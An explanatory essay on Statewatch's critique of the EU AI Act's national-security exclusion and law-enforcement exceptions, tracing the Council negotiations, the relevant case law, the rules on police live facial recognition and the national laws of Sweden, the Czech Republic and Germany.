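# Statewatch on the police and national-security exemptions in the EU AI Act

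## Statewatch and the negotiation of the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. It also contains many exemptions for police forces, migration authorities and national-security bodies. Member-state governments wanted these exemptions, and civil-liberties groups fought them throughout the negotiations. Statewatch, a London organisation that monitors EU policy on policing and migration, was one of those groups, and in 2025 it published a long critique of the final Act.

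A small collective founded Statewatch in 1991, shortly before justice and home affairs formally became part of the EU's structures. Statewatch recalled its early years in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), an interview series run by the network European Digital Rights. Its then director, Tony Bunyan, went to every meeting of the EU's justice and home affairs ministers as a journalist. He questioned officials there and gave reporters and parliamentarians official papers that governments had meant to keep secret. The organisation also complained repeatedly about secrecy to the European Ombudsman. It still works in much the same way, through formal requests for documents, leaks, short commentaries and joint campaigns. Statewatch is a registered charity funded by grants and donations. It often posts official documents beside its own commentary, so readers can check one against the other.

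### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 lists the banned practices, which include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The Act permits high-risk systems under certain conditions. Annex III lists many of them by use, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database) and various tools for policing, border control and the courts. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. Between them they must assess and reduce risks, document the system, keep logs and ensure human oversight. Providers must also register most such systems in an EU database. Further transparency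 rules require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at a generated image, and separate obligations apply to general-purpose models.

Some practices fall into more than one of these categories. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law prohibits police use of live biometric identification "in principle" but permits it, with prior authorisation, in listed situations such as the search for a missing person. Running the same search later on recorded footage counts as high-risk.

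The AI Act exempts security agencies from its rules in two ways, which Statewatch and its allies tend to list together as loopholes although they work quite differently. The national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) takes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes out of the Act altogether. A law-enforcement exception releases police, and often migration authorities, from one particular duty or ban, while the Act's other rules still apply to them.

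### Behind closed doors

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, the institution in which member-state governments negotiate and vote. The Council unanimously adopted its position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022, and Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023. The two then reconciled their texts in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that include the Commission.

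The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) shows how the Act was negotiated. Spain, which then held the Presidency, the six-month chairmanship of the Council, sent this note to the other governments' ambassadors on 24 November 2023. Officials had set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version and the Council's version row by row in parallel columns, with a fourth column for the draft agreement. Green rows needed only confirmation, while red ones needed a political decision. Technical staff met between the political sessions to settle what they could. The Presidency negotiated for all the governments, and when it wanted to depart from the general approach it asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate, as it had done in July, September and October.

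The institutions negotiated the Act in five political trilogues. At the first, held on the day of Parliament's vote, they only stated their priorities. In July they agreed some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on supporting innovation. The Presidency hoped to settle the Act's scope and its list of high-risk uses at the October session in Strasbourg, but failed. Three weeks later the negotiators agreed on how to classify a system as high-risk, but not on the bans or the "law enforcement package". That left twelve topics for the fifth trilogue, which opened on 6 December. These included the bans, the law-enforcement exceptions and the national-security exclusion, which were the questions that mattered most to Statewatch.

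The final talks took over 36 hours in total, the first 22 without a break, according to *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group that had campaigned against the exemptions. On the last day, Friday 8 December, the negotiators met from nine in the morning until shortly before midnight. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions, reported that they spent the day on prohibited practices and national security, and that the Council seemed to have the upper hand. The institutions announced the deal on 9 December.

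ECNL also complained that the Presidency had pressed Parliament's sleep-deprived negotiators into compromises on national security and policing that no preparatory meeting had discussed. The negotiators had already explored the bans and the law-enforcement package on 24 October, and the Spanish note lists national security among the topics for decision, so the complaint could be true only of particular wordings, not of the subjects themselves.

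Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Under the timetable adopted that year, the bans applied six months after the Act entered into force, and most of the other rules were to apply after two years.

### What Statewatch published, and when

During the early negotiations, Statewatch mostly contributed by making drafts public. In November 2021 it published a progress report by the Slovenian Presidency and the compromise text that governments received the same day. The Presidency said it had "extended" the purposes for which police could use live biometric identification and clarified that others could run such systems on their behalf. The draft allowed this use against threats to critical infrastructure as well as to life and health, and in searches for people suspected or convicted of offences on the European arrest warrant list that carry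 a maximum sentence of at least three years. Slovenia had also removed crime analytics from the list of high-risk uses. Statewatch quoted the key passages and published the documents, so very little of this account depends on its interpretation.

Statewatch's report of April 2022, on a draft by the French Presidency, quoted at length from an analysis by EurActiv, the EU affairs news site that had broken the story, and added the full text of the draft. According to EurActiv, France wanted to drop the requirement that a threat be "imminent" and to allow biometric searches for suspects in any offence that could bring at least five years' detention. France also proposed to keep police and migration systems out of the public register of high-risk AI. EurActiv also presented the protection of infrastructure as an addition. It was new compared with the Commission's proposal, but the Slovenian draft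 had contained it five months earlier. Statewatch's two reports together show successive Presidencies moving in the same direction, but the changes they describe can't simply be added together.

In June 2022 Statewatch posted France's consolidated text, with hardly any comment, the day before a Council working party was due to discuss it. Other work that year was more openly critical. A report in September discussed "sensitive operational data", the Act's term for data on police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. *A clear and present danger*, Statewatch's briefing on the proposal, dealt with the gaps in protection for migrants and refugees. In December Statewatch published a joint statement on the same theme, signed by more than 160 organisations and 29 individuals.

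Once the trilogues began, Statewatch published mainly joint appeals. These show which positions it endorsed, but they are weaker evidence of its own analysis than texts its staff wrote. In July 2023 it published a statement from what it described as "more than 150" civil-society organisations, although the printed list has 150 entries and names two organisations twice. Thirteen groups, not including Statewatch, had drafted the statement. The signatories demanded a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, live or recorded, by anyone. They also wanted the law-enforcement exceptions removed and every police use of high-risk AI entered in the public register. Statewatch itself wrote only a short introduction, which said that the Council had "consistently sided with loosening restrictions on police uses of AI whilst increasing secrecy". The drafts Statewatch had published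 in 2021 and 2022 support that claim fairly well.

Two more appeals followed in September 2023, shortly before the negotiators turned to the bans. EDRi coordinated the one on policing, which Statewatch published under the title *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*, with 115 signatories, both individuals and associations. Its annex goes through the draft article by article and names the exceptions the signatories wanted removed. The other was an open letter on the rule of law from more than 60 organisations, drafted by ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum. In the text Statewatch published, the signatories asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment of every high-risk system, in which the deployer would set out in writing, before first use, whom the system may harm and how. They opposed a blanket national-security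 exclusion and a change to Article 6 that would let providers declare their own systems not to be high-risk.

After the deal, Statewatch published much less about the Act. Its newsletter of 14 December 2023 lists none of its own reports on the Act from the days around the agreement, though it links to a Euronews opinion piece on governments and police AI. The issue of 18 January 2024 has no report on the Act either. Statewatch seems to have given much of its attention to the EU's new migration and asylum laws, which were going through at the same time. In March it appeared as a member of the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition behind ENAR's *A dangerous precedent* (2024), a statement on the Act's treatment of migrants, and in its newsletter of 11 April it pointed readers to critiques of the final text by EDRi and ECNL.

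Statewatch published its own full reading of the Act sixteen months after the deal, in *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025). Chris Jones is Statewatch's director and Romain Lanneau is a researcher there; the European AI & Society Foundation supported the work. *Automating Authority* covers "security AI", its term for AI used in policing, borders, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. Only one of its main sections concerns the Act. The others follow projects at EU agencies such as Europol and the infrastructure that officials are building for them. The report draws on access-to-documents requests, open data and material that came through "non-official routes". Jones and Lanneau write that some people will see these developments as largely positive and others as largely negative, and they place themselves in the second group.

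Statewatch concludes that the Act creates the conditions for more security AI and subjects that AI to extremely limited accountability, oversight and transparency. It concedes that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply, and it expects years of litigation over how they fit together with the Act.

Statewatch's most striking document is an internal planning paper of February 2023 from the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. The group worked to weaken the draft Act, and in the paper it credited its efforts with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". It had every reason to exaggerate its influence, and the passage doesn't establish which changes governments would have made anyway. But the paper is good evidence that police lobbied the Council and believed the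 lobbying had worked.

The report is best read in full, because its summaries overstate what its detailed text describes. According to the summary of exemptions, high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities fall outside the Act until at least 2030. Statewatch's accompanying press release, *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, gives the date as 2031. The detailed section describes only a grace period for systems already in use before certain cut-off dates. Under the adopted timetable, a police force that bought a newly marketed system after August 2026 would have had no grace period.

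### Records from outside Statewatch

Since Statewatch was a party to the argument, its account needs checking against records that other people produced or obtained. Three are especially useful.

In a note of November 2023, the Spanish Presidency asked governments six questions about how far they could compromise, including on the bans, the law-enforcement exceptions and national security. The note is an official source written two weeks before the deal. It gives the Presidency's proposals and its sense of the governments' limits, but not their replies. The German news site netzpolitik.org published a Council text, which lets readers compare the wording, though wording alone seldom shows which government asked for it.

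Investigate Europe, a group of journalists from several countries, addressed that gap by studying more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings. The reporters chose which findings to publish. Jones and Lanneau cite Investigate Europe for their statement that France played a key role in watering down the safeguards, so on that point the Statewatch and Investigate Europe accounts amount to one piece of evidence.

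## The exclusion of national security

Article 2(3) of the Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI for military purposes, and the proposal had no exclusion for national security. Governments added national security to the list of excluded uses in 2022. The Spanish Presidency removed it in November 2023, but it was back on the list by the end of January 2024.

### Five versions of one paragraph

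| Version | Excluded uses | Only if exclusive? | Place of national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | Not mentioned |
| General approach, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No | An excluded use |
| Presidency draft, 24 November 2023 | Military, defence | No | A competence of the member states |
| Council text tabled in the December 2023 trilogue | Military, defence | Yes | A competence of the member states |
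| Final text of January 2024, kept in the Act | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Both |

In the general approach, governments added national security to the list and dropped the word "exclusively". They applied the exclusion regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activity, so a private contractor could benefit as much as an intelligence service. They also extended it to systems that operate outside the EU but deliver their results to users inside it.

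Parliament would not accept this. The Presidency of the Council of the European Union described two softer options in a note of October 2023. The first was a single sentence, closer to the treaties, leaving member states' responsibility for defence and national security intact "in line with EU law". The second kept the general approach for defence but took looser wording on national security from the Data Act, another recent EU law, and mentioned the relevant case law in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

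By late November the Presidency had settled on something like the second option. In the Council of the European Union note of 24 November, it told governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" on their wording, and it split the paragraph in two. The first half preserved the member states' competences concerning "public security or national security". The second half listed the excluded uses, which no longer included national security. This mattered because listing a purpose excludes a system from the Act directly, whereas preserving a competence leaves open which AI systems are excluded. The draft was generous to governments in one respect, though, because it mentioned public security, which is ordinary police business and was absent from the general approach.

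The Council tabled its next version during the December trilogue, and Henning published it in *The Member States' Wish List*. This version dropped public security, restored the word "exclusively", and still listed only military and defence purposes. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks digital regulation, describes the deal of 9 December in the same terms in its entry *Reached Council and Parliament agreement on AI Act*.

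The compromise text in the Council of the European Union note of 26 January 2024 excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Presidency told ambassadors that it had "fine tuned" the wording to match other recent laws. That is a fair description of the change from the general approach, but the new wording also restored the national security exclusion, which Parliament had resisted and which was absent from the text tabled in December.

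The words probably returned on 8 December, the last day of talks. The exemption was still undecided that morning, and governments led by France were asking for a broad one, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Agence Europe called the day's result on security a victory for the Council. A day later, the EurActiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi described a broad exemption for national security in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Europe Advances Its AI Act*. But he also said that some articles had no agreed text yet, so officials may have settled the exact wording in the following weeks.

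### Who wanted it, and on what ground

France was especially insistent. Its representative told a meeting of ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Investigate Europe. The exemption was already in the draft, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the position ambassadors settled that day included it at the wish of "a number of Member States". At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. A source on Parliament's side told Investigate Europe that their side had lost the battle, which had been one of the toughest.

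The minutes are good evidence of what France wanted. Investigate Europe's explanation of them is less reliable. The journalists write that the draft would have allowed only the military to conduct surveillance in public spaces, but the Commission's Article 2(3) determined which AI systems the Act would govern, not who could conduct such surveillance.

The governments' legal basis for the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act (12a in the drafts) cites this article, the operational needs of security work, and the national rules that already govern that work.

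If the treaty already reserves national security to the member states, it isn't obvious why the Act had to exclude it again. The Presidency answered that doubts might persist about what the concept covers, which made it "imperative to spell out this exception". Bertuzzi suggested a less innocent reason, that enforcing the limits of the treaties takes the EU Court of Justice, while national courts can apply an exemption written into the Act. This overstates the difference, since national courts also apply the treaties and can refer questions about the Act to the Court of Justice. Still, a police force can cite an express clause and leave it to others to bring a case.

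Statewatch had opposed the clause before the final talks, in the rule-of-law letter that it co-signed in September 2023 and published in *Civil society calls on legislators*. The signatories argued that national security has no commonly accepted definition and so invites abuse. They cited as a precedent the use of Pegasus spyware in some member states against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. They accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting rights, but wanted the Act to apply and any departure from it to be assessed case by case under the Charter and the Court's rulings.

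Pegasus shows how far governments can stretch the term "national security", but it is weaker evidence that the AI Act would have helped, because software that breaks into a phone need not involve AI. ECNL, which had helped to draft the letter, raised a more direct concern in *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article for EDRi. It feared that authorities could "recycle" banned systems for the exclusive purpose of national security. The final wording permits this, because the bans in Article 5 are part of the Act, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for that purpose.

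### What "exclusively" does

In *Automating Authority*, Jones and Lanneau conclude that whether the Act applies depends on what an AI system is used for, not on which agency uses it. If the police use a system for national security, the Act does not apply, whether a company sells the system openly, a state agency builds it in-house or the two develop it together.

The Act's text clearly supports Statewatch on agencies, but Statewatch's account leaves out the word "exclusively". Recital 24 shows why this word matters when a system has more than one use. A company that markets a system for both national security and policing must comply with the Act. If an agency uses a system built for national security in police work, even temporarily, it must ensure that the system complies. But when an agency uses ordinary police software for national security, the Act does not cover that use.

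The provider's duties therefore depend on the purposes for which it markets the system, while the deployer's depend on each use. Statewatch's reading is right about deployers but too broad for providers.

A single search that serves both purposes is harder to classify. On the ordinary meaning of "exclusively", the Act still covers it. Recital 24 doesn't address such a search, and it describes the basic exclusion without that word, because the Presidency kept the recital's wording from the Council's mandate while the article changed. The article should prevail, since recitals help to interpret an EU law but aren't binding. Even so, the mismatch could help a government's lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply.

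### The data-retention rulings

Jones and Lanneau also report an argument by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) relies mainly on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on national laws that required telecoms companies to keep data about their customers' communications. Governments had argued that EU law did not apply to such laws because they concerned national security.

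The Court disagreed. Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling as exempting only purely governmental activity from EU law on this ground. Once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU rules apply and the Court can review the measure. The Court took the same approach that day in *Privacy International*, which concerned a British law requiring telecoms companies to pass data to the security agencies. Vogiatzoglou told Investigate Europe that the exclusion also goes against a 2022 ruling.

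Governments then proposed a broader exclusion in 2021, covering both public and private bodies, in the draft ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. Article 2(3) of the AI Act repeats it almost word for word. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the clause "arguably" contravenes the case law, and treats that case law as part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the Act.

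This goes further than the rulings. In the data-retention cases, the Court was interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, an older law regulating telecoms companies, whose exclusion for state security doesn't extend to every "type of entity". The AI Act's exclusion expressly does. To bring private contractors back under the Act, the Court would have to hold part of the clause invalid, which would require a rule in the treaties or the Charter obliging the EU to regulate those contractors. Article 4(2) limits what the EU may do, but doesn't obviously oblige it to legislate up to that limit.

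Other parts of the case law carry over more easily because they don't depend on the wording of one directive. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly, and in both rulings of 2020 it held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by citing national security as its aim. In *La Quadrature du Net* it also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The general risk of disturbances, even serious ones, falls under public security. The signatories of the 2023 letter were therefore only partly right about the missing definition, because the Court had supplied one, though governments may not share it.

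The definition is hard to apply. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law describes public security in much the same terms, as protection against serious threats to institutions and to the survival of the population. The two concepts differ partly in timing, since a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while the risk to public security is general and permanent. A company can't judge which of the two will apply when it puts a product on the market.

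Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024 that until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities have to keep the exclusion within its limits, and that countries may differ widely in how they do so. More recently, in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) count Article 2 among the broad carve-outs that leave much biometric surveillance largely unregulated.

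### One demonstration, two purposes

Suppose that police run live facial recognition on the crowd at a large demonstration. In the morning they are looking for a man suspected of murder. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies, and they must meet its conditions for live facial recognition. In the afternoon the same officers, with the same cameras and software, search the crowd for members of a group that is preparing a terrorist attack. They now give national security as their only purpose. If that is correct, these parts of the Act no longer bind them:

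- the ban on live facial recognition, along with the closed list of permitted purposes and the need for a national law that allows the search;
- authorisation by a court or an independent authority;
- the fundamental rights impact assessment;
- registration of the system and notification of its use to the supervisory authority;
- the deployer's continuing duties, such as human oversight, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

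The provider sold the software for police work, so it must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Vogiatzoglou expects this to limit the exclusion in practice, because security agencies often can't build such tools without industry, and a product made only for national security may not be profitable. This is a reason to expect better software, but it does little to restrain the officers, who can buy a compliant product and still use it outside the Act.

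Other laws still restrict the national-security uses of AI that the Act excludes. EU data protection law has its own exclusion for national security, but on Vogiatzoglou's reading, the rulings of the EU Court of Justice keep it narrow. If the police compare faces in a crowd with photographs from their own criminal files or from a private company, data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights should apply. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state and has no general exclusion for national security. According to Jones and Lanneau, the European Court of Human Rights requires a high level of justification for facial recognition in public places. National constitutions and the laws on policing and intelligence also apply.

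Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, therefore expects the Act's exemptions to have little practical effect. He told Investigate Europe that it is "not correct" to infer from an exception that a practice is allowed. He is right as a matter of law, because the exclusion gives the police no power to scan anyone. But the remaining laws may be less effective than the duties the exclusion removes. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches on the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said in the same article that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain.

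The officers' explanation also has to be true. If they in fact feared blocked roads or broken windows, the afternoon search concerned public security under the Court's definition, and the Act applied all along. Investigate Europe's journalists overlook this when they write that police with "national security concerns" could now freely target climate demonstrations. Jones and Lanneau quote the sentence and rightly reply that the practicalities may be more complicated. But the police are the first to classify the search. Once they have called it national security, they need not register the system or notify the supervisory authority, so the authority may never learn of the search or get to question it.

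The Act can also apply again if the purpose changes. If detectives later run the recordings through the software to identify people who threw stones, they are using it for law enforcement and must follow the rules for recorded footage. It is less clear whether the Act applies if they only receive the names found in the afternoon. Nobody has run a new search, but if sharing the names was planned from the start, it would be hard to call the purpose exclusively national security.

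Member states can close some of these gaps in their own law, because the exclusion leaves national security to them. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan warned that the exemptions could enable mass surveillance of protests and recommended that Slovenia adopt stricter safeguards and transparent oversight.

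## Live facial recognition and biometric categorisation by police

In the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted to let police use it for certain purposes. The Act adopted in 2024 bans its use for law enforcement, except for a list of permitted purposes. Parliament did secure a narrower list than some governments had wanted, along with extra safeguards.

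According to the Council of the European Union note of 24 November 2023, Parliament had removed every exception from the ban on "real-time" identification and broadened the ban's scope. It had also added a ban on "post" identification, which means searching recorded footage. The Presidency told the other governments that it was aware of their "very limited flexibilities" on this issue. It proposed to narrow the live ban and offer safeguards in return, including oversight and "limited reporting obligations at EU level". It also proposed to classify searches of recordings as high-risk instead of banning them.

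### What the police must do before a search

Article 5(1)(h), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the rest of the Act, prohibits police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that this ban applies only to use, so companies may still develop and sell such systems. The police may use them if this is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

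- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed offences, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

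The European Commission's *Annex II* page lists the offences: terrorism, human trafficking, sexual exploitation of children, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, murder or grievous bodily injury, the organ trade, nuclear trafficking, kidnapping, crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, the seizure of aircraft or ships, rape, environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, sabotage, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of these. The annex does not define these offences, and some cover a wide range of conduct. The four-year threshold depends on national sentencing law, so the same act could justify a search in one country but not in another.

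Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that sets out which of the aims and offences it accepts and how police are to request and use authorisations. The state may set stricter rules than the Act's, and must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them.

Police may use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", but the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past to find that person. Police must therefore weigh the harm they expect from not searching against the consequences for everyone concerned, and national law must limit the time, place and people covered.

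A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, has to approve each use. It needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. Urgency changes the order of some steps:

| Requirement | Ordinary search | Urgent search |
|---|---|---|
| National law allowing the search | Before | Before |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Before | Before |
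| Registration of the system | Before | Afterwards, without undue delay |
| Authorisation | Before | Request within 24 hours of the start |
| Notification of the supervisory authorities | For each use | For each use |

Jones and Lanneau explain that police can reuse their first impact assessment in similar cases. This makes the requirement less demanding than the table might suggest.

Each year the supervisory authorities report to the Commission on the uses that police have notified to them. The Commission then publishes its own report based on the combined figures.

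### Which side gained

The exceptions are narrower than in the drafts that governments circulated in 2021 and 2022. The final Act has 16 categories of offence and a four-year threshold, while Slovenia had proposed the 32 categories of the European arrest warrant list and a three-year threshold. The Act leaves out Slovenia's proposed aim of protecting critical infrastructure, although police can still search for someone they suspect of sabotage. It requires threats to life and safety to be "imminent", a word France had wanted to drop, but does not require this of terrorist attacks.

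Parliament also secured the impact assessment, which the Council's position did not include. The Presidency considered some form of it "absolutely necessary" for a deal, but wanted it to be light.

Governments gained most on recorded footage. The ban does not cover it, so police can search it without having one of the three aims, and only the rules for high-risk systems apply. A 2026 amendment to the Act deferred those rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had proposed that they start no later than December 2027.

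These searches can draw on very large image collections. According to EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition*, the Czech police have a system containing millions of identity card and passport photographs. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has proposed letting police compare faces with publicly accessible pictures online. Jones and Lanneau write that the Commission reportedly warned Germany that an earlier government plan of this kind would be illegal.

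### A search that the judge refuses

Suppose detectives hear at 5:30 p.m. that a man suspected of armed robbery will soon change trains at a large station. Their country allows live facial recognition for this offence, and the police have already assessed and registered their system. They think they have no time to get a judge's authorisation, so at 6 p.m. they start comparing every face on the concourse with the man's photograph.

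The detectives must now request authorisation without undue delay, and by six on Wednesday evening at the latest. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. If the detectives apply at noon on Wednesday and the judge decides at eight that evening, the cameras will have run for 26 hours without authorisation. The detectives will still have met the 24-hour limit, although the judge may well ask why they needed 18 hours to apply.

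The judge refuses because the informant had named the train and the platform, so two officers with a photograph could have waited there. The police must stop the search at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. But the system has already scanned everyone who crossed the concourse since Tuesday evening, and Article 5 does not require the police to tell them.

If the system had found the man on Tuesday night, the officers would have needed more than the match to arrest him, such as his identity card, because the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that relies solely on the system's output. After the refusal, they would have had to delete the match. Article 5 does not specify whether they must also release him, or whether a court may consider the stolen cash they found in his bag. National criminal procedure would decide both questions, and in some countries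 the police might still benefit from a search they should never have started.

The police must still notify the supervisory authorities of the search, and the refusal should appear in the annual figures. If national security had been their only purpose, none of these rules would have applied.

### Statewatch's objections and the governments' case

Jones and Lanneau object that the ban covers only law enforcement, which "of course allows" the same surveillance for other purposes, such as border control, or in the workplace. They are right about the ban, but a practice outside it can still be illegal, because Article 5 leaves the EU's general restrictions on biometric data in place for purposes other than law enforcement. The Czech football club in EDRi's article, whose plan for facial recognition cameras provoked protests from fans, would have to comply with those restrictions even if the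 ban did not apply to it.

Statewatch also points out that the Act never defines a single "use", although police must obtain authorisation for each use and notify the authorities of it. One use could be a search for one suspect on one evening, or a month of scanning at an airport. Under the second definition, a court would examine far fewer requests, and the practice would look rare in the annual figures.

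Statewatch overstates what the police can do in urgent cases. Jones and Lanneau write that the police can ignore the need for prior authorisation, but they can only postpone the request. Still, the station example shows that a late refusal can't undo the scanning.

Jones and Lanneau's complaint about the public reports is more convincing. The Commission will publish combined figures without sensitive operational data, and they expect the public to get a "sanitised, partial version". The Presidency had itself proposed only "limited" reporting. The Commission's template for the national reports must include the number of decisions on requests and their results. The public will therefore learn how often courts approved requests, but perhaps not where the cameras were or how many faces they scanned.

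Statewatch is less convincing when it warns that travellers may not find out about surveillance in other countries because the Commission does not have to publish the national rules it receives. Member states publish their own laws, though a traveller may have trouble finding or reading them.

Jones and Lanneau set out the safeguards, including the limits on time, place and people, the impact assessment, and the deletion of data after a refusal. They also cite the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, as saying that governments will have to assess whether they could achieve their purpose without biometric data. But they doubt that mass biometric surveillance "in any form" is compatible with democratic norms. A better authorisation procedure would not resolve that objection, because it is to scanning everyone in the first place.

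The governments defend live facial recognition by pointing to the people they hope to find or protect. In the German debate, supporters said it could help in the search for a kidnapped child. Sweden's justice minister argued that to push back gang crime "the police must have access to effective tools", according to Reuters' *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition* (2025). Gang shootings there had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, as reported in Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. These deaths explain why the government wanted new powers, but they don't show that live facial recognition would have prevented any of them. A kidnapping is a stronger case because the police have a particular person to look for and little time, but it doesn't justify a permanent system.

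### Sweden, the Czech Republic and Germany

In *Automating Authority* (April 2025), Jones and Lanneau named Sweden and the Czech Republic as countries planning laws on live facial recognition. Both now have them, and the German parliament has passed one too.

The Swedish law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police may look for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or exploitation, for people about to commit a serious violent crime, and for people suspected or convicted of crimes that can bring four years or more in prison. The law is stricter than the Act on missing persons, because police must suspect that the person is the victim of a crime. Urgent searches follow the Act's 24-hour rule. Before first use, the police and the Swedish Security Service must each carry out an impact assessment, and the national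 privacy authority supervises the searches.

The weak point is that a prosecutor could grant the permit. The Riksdag's own summary says "a prosecutor or court", although Biometric Update mentions only a court. The AI Act requires authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority, and it isn't obvious that a prosecutor leading the investigation would qualify as either.

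The Czech case is the best test so far of whether the ban has any effect. Police had used live recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. They switched it off in August 2025. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reports that the police attributed the shutdown to changes in Czech law, made in line with the Act, that required a judge to approve any future use. So the Act did stop an existing system, although the police kept it running for six months after the ban began to apply.

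The shutdown was temporary. Danovky.cz reports that the administrator of the airport's security system applied for permission in December 2025, and that only the presiding judge of the High Court can grant it. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* reports that the court then approved the system under a limited, temporary permit. The system has no internet connection and stores data for 90 days, and trained staff have to assess the matches. EDRi has since reported that the cameras are running again.

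Prague's airport system also shows why the meaning of "each use" matters. It compares passers-by with a police database of suspects, missing persons and crime victims. This is hard to reconcile with a search for one "specifically targeted individual", unless the police have separately justified including every person in the database. If the permit counts as one use, the statistics will count all the scanning it allows as a single decision, however long the scanning lasts.

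In EDRi's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* (2024), the Czech digital-rights group Iuridicum Remedium warned that under the government's proposal, virtually anyone could become a target and the cameras could spread from airports to other public spaces. Jones and Lanneau thought the proposal was an attempt to sidestep even the Act's limited protections. The outcome was better than these critics had expected. A judge had to approve the airport system before it could return, which is a real protection, but it is still unclear whether the system will spread.

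Germany's law came last, passing both chambers on 25 September 2026, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The Bundestag had to repeat its July vote because the law needed a majority of all members, or 316 votes, and this time 322 voted for it. The Federal Police may use live recognition at railway stations and other places within their jurisdiction, but only in special situations of danger. In Germany, the detectives in the station example might therefore have had no right to start live recognition unless the robber still posed an urgent danger. The Greens had questioned the legal basis for live recognition, and The Left had warned that the law would normalise excessive surveillance.

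### Sorting people by their biometric data

Biometric categorisation software assigns people to groups without necessarily identifying them. Parliament wanted to ban it, but the Presidency offered only "a very limited prohibition". Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people individually from their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

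The dispute is about the end of the clause, which says that the ban does not cover using biometric data to label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Jones and Lanneau see two ways to read this. The words about law enforcement could describe the labelling and filtering that remains legal, or they could add a separate exception that allows police to categorise biometric data generally.

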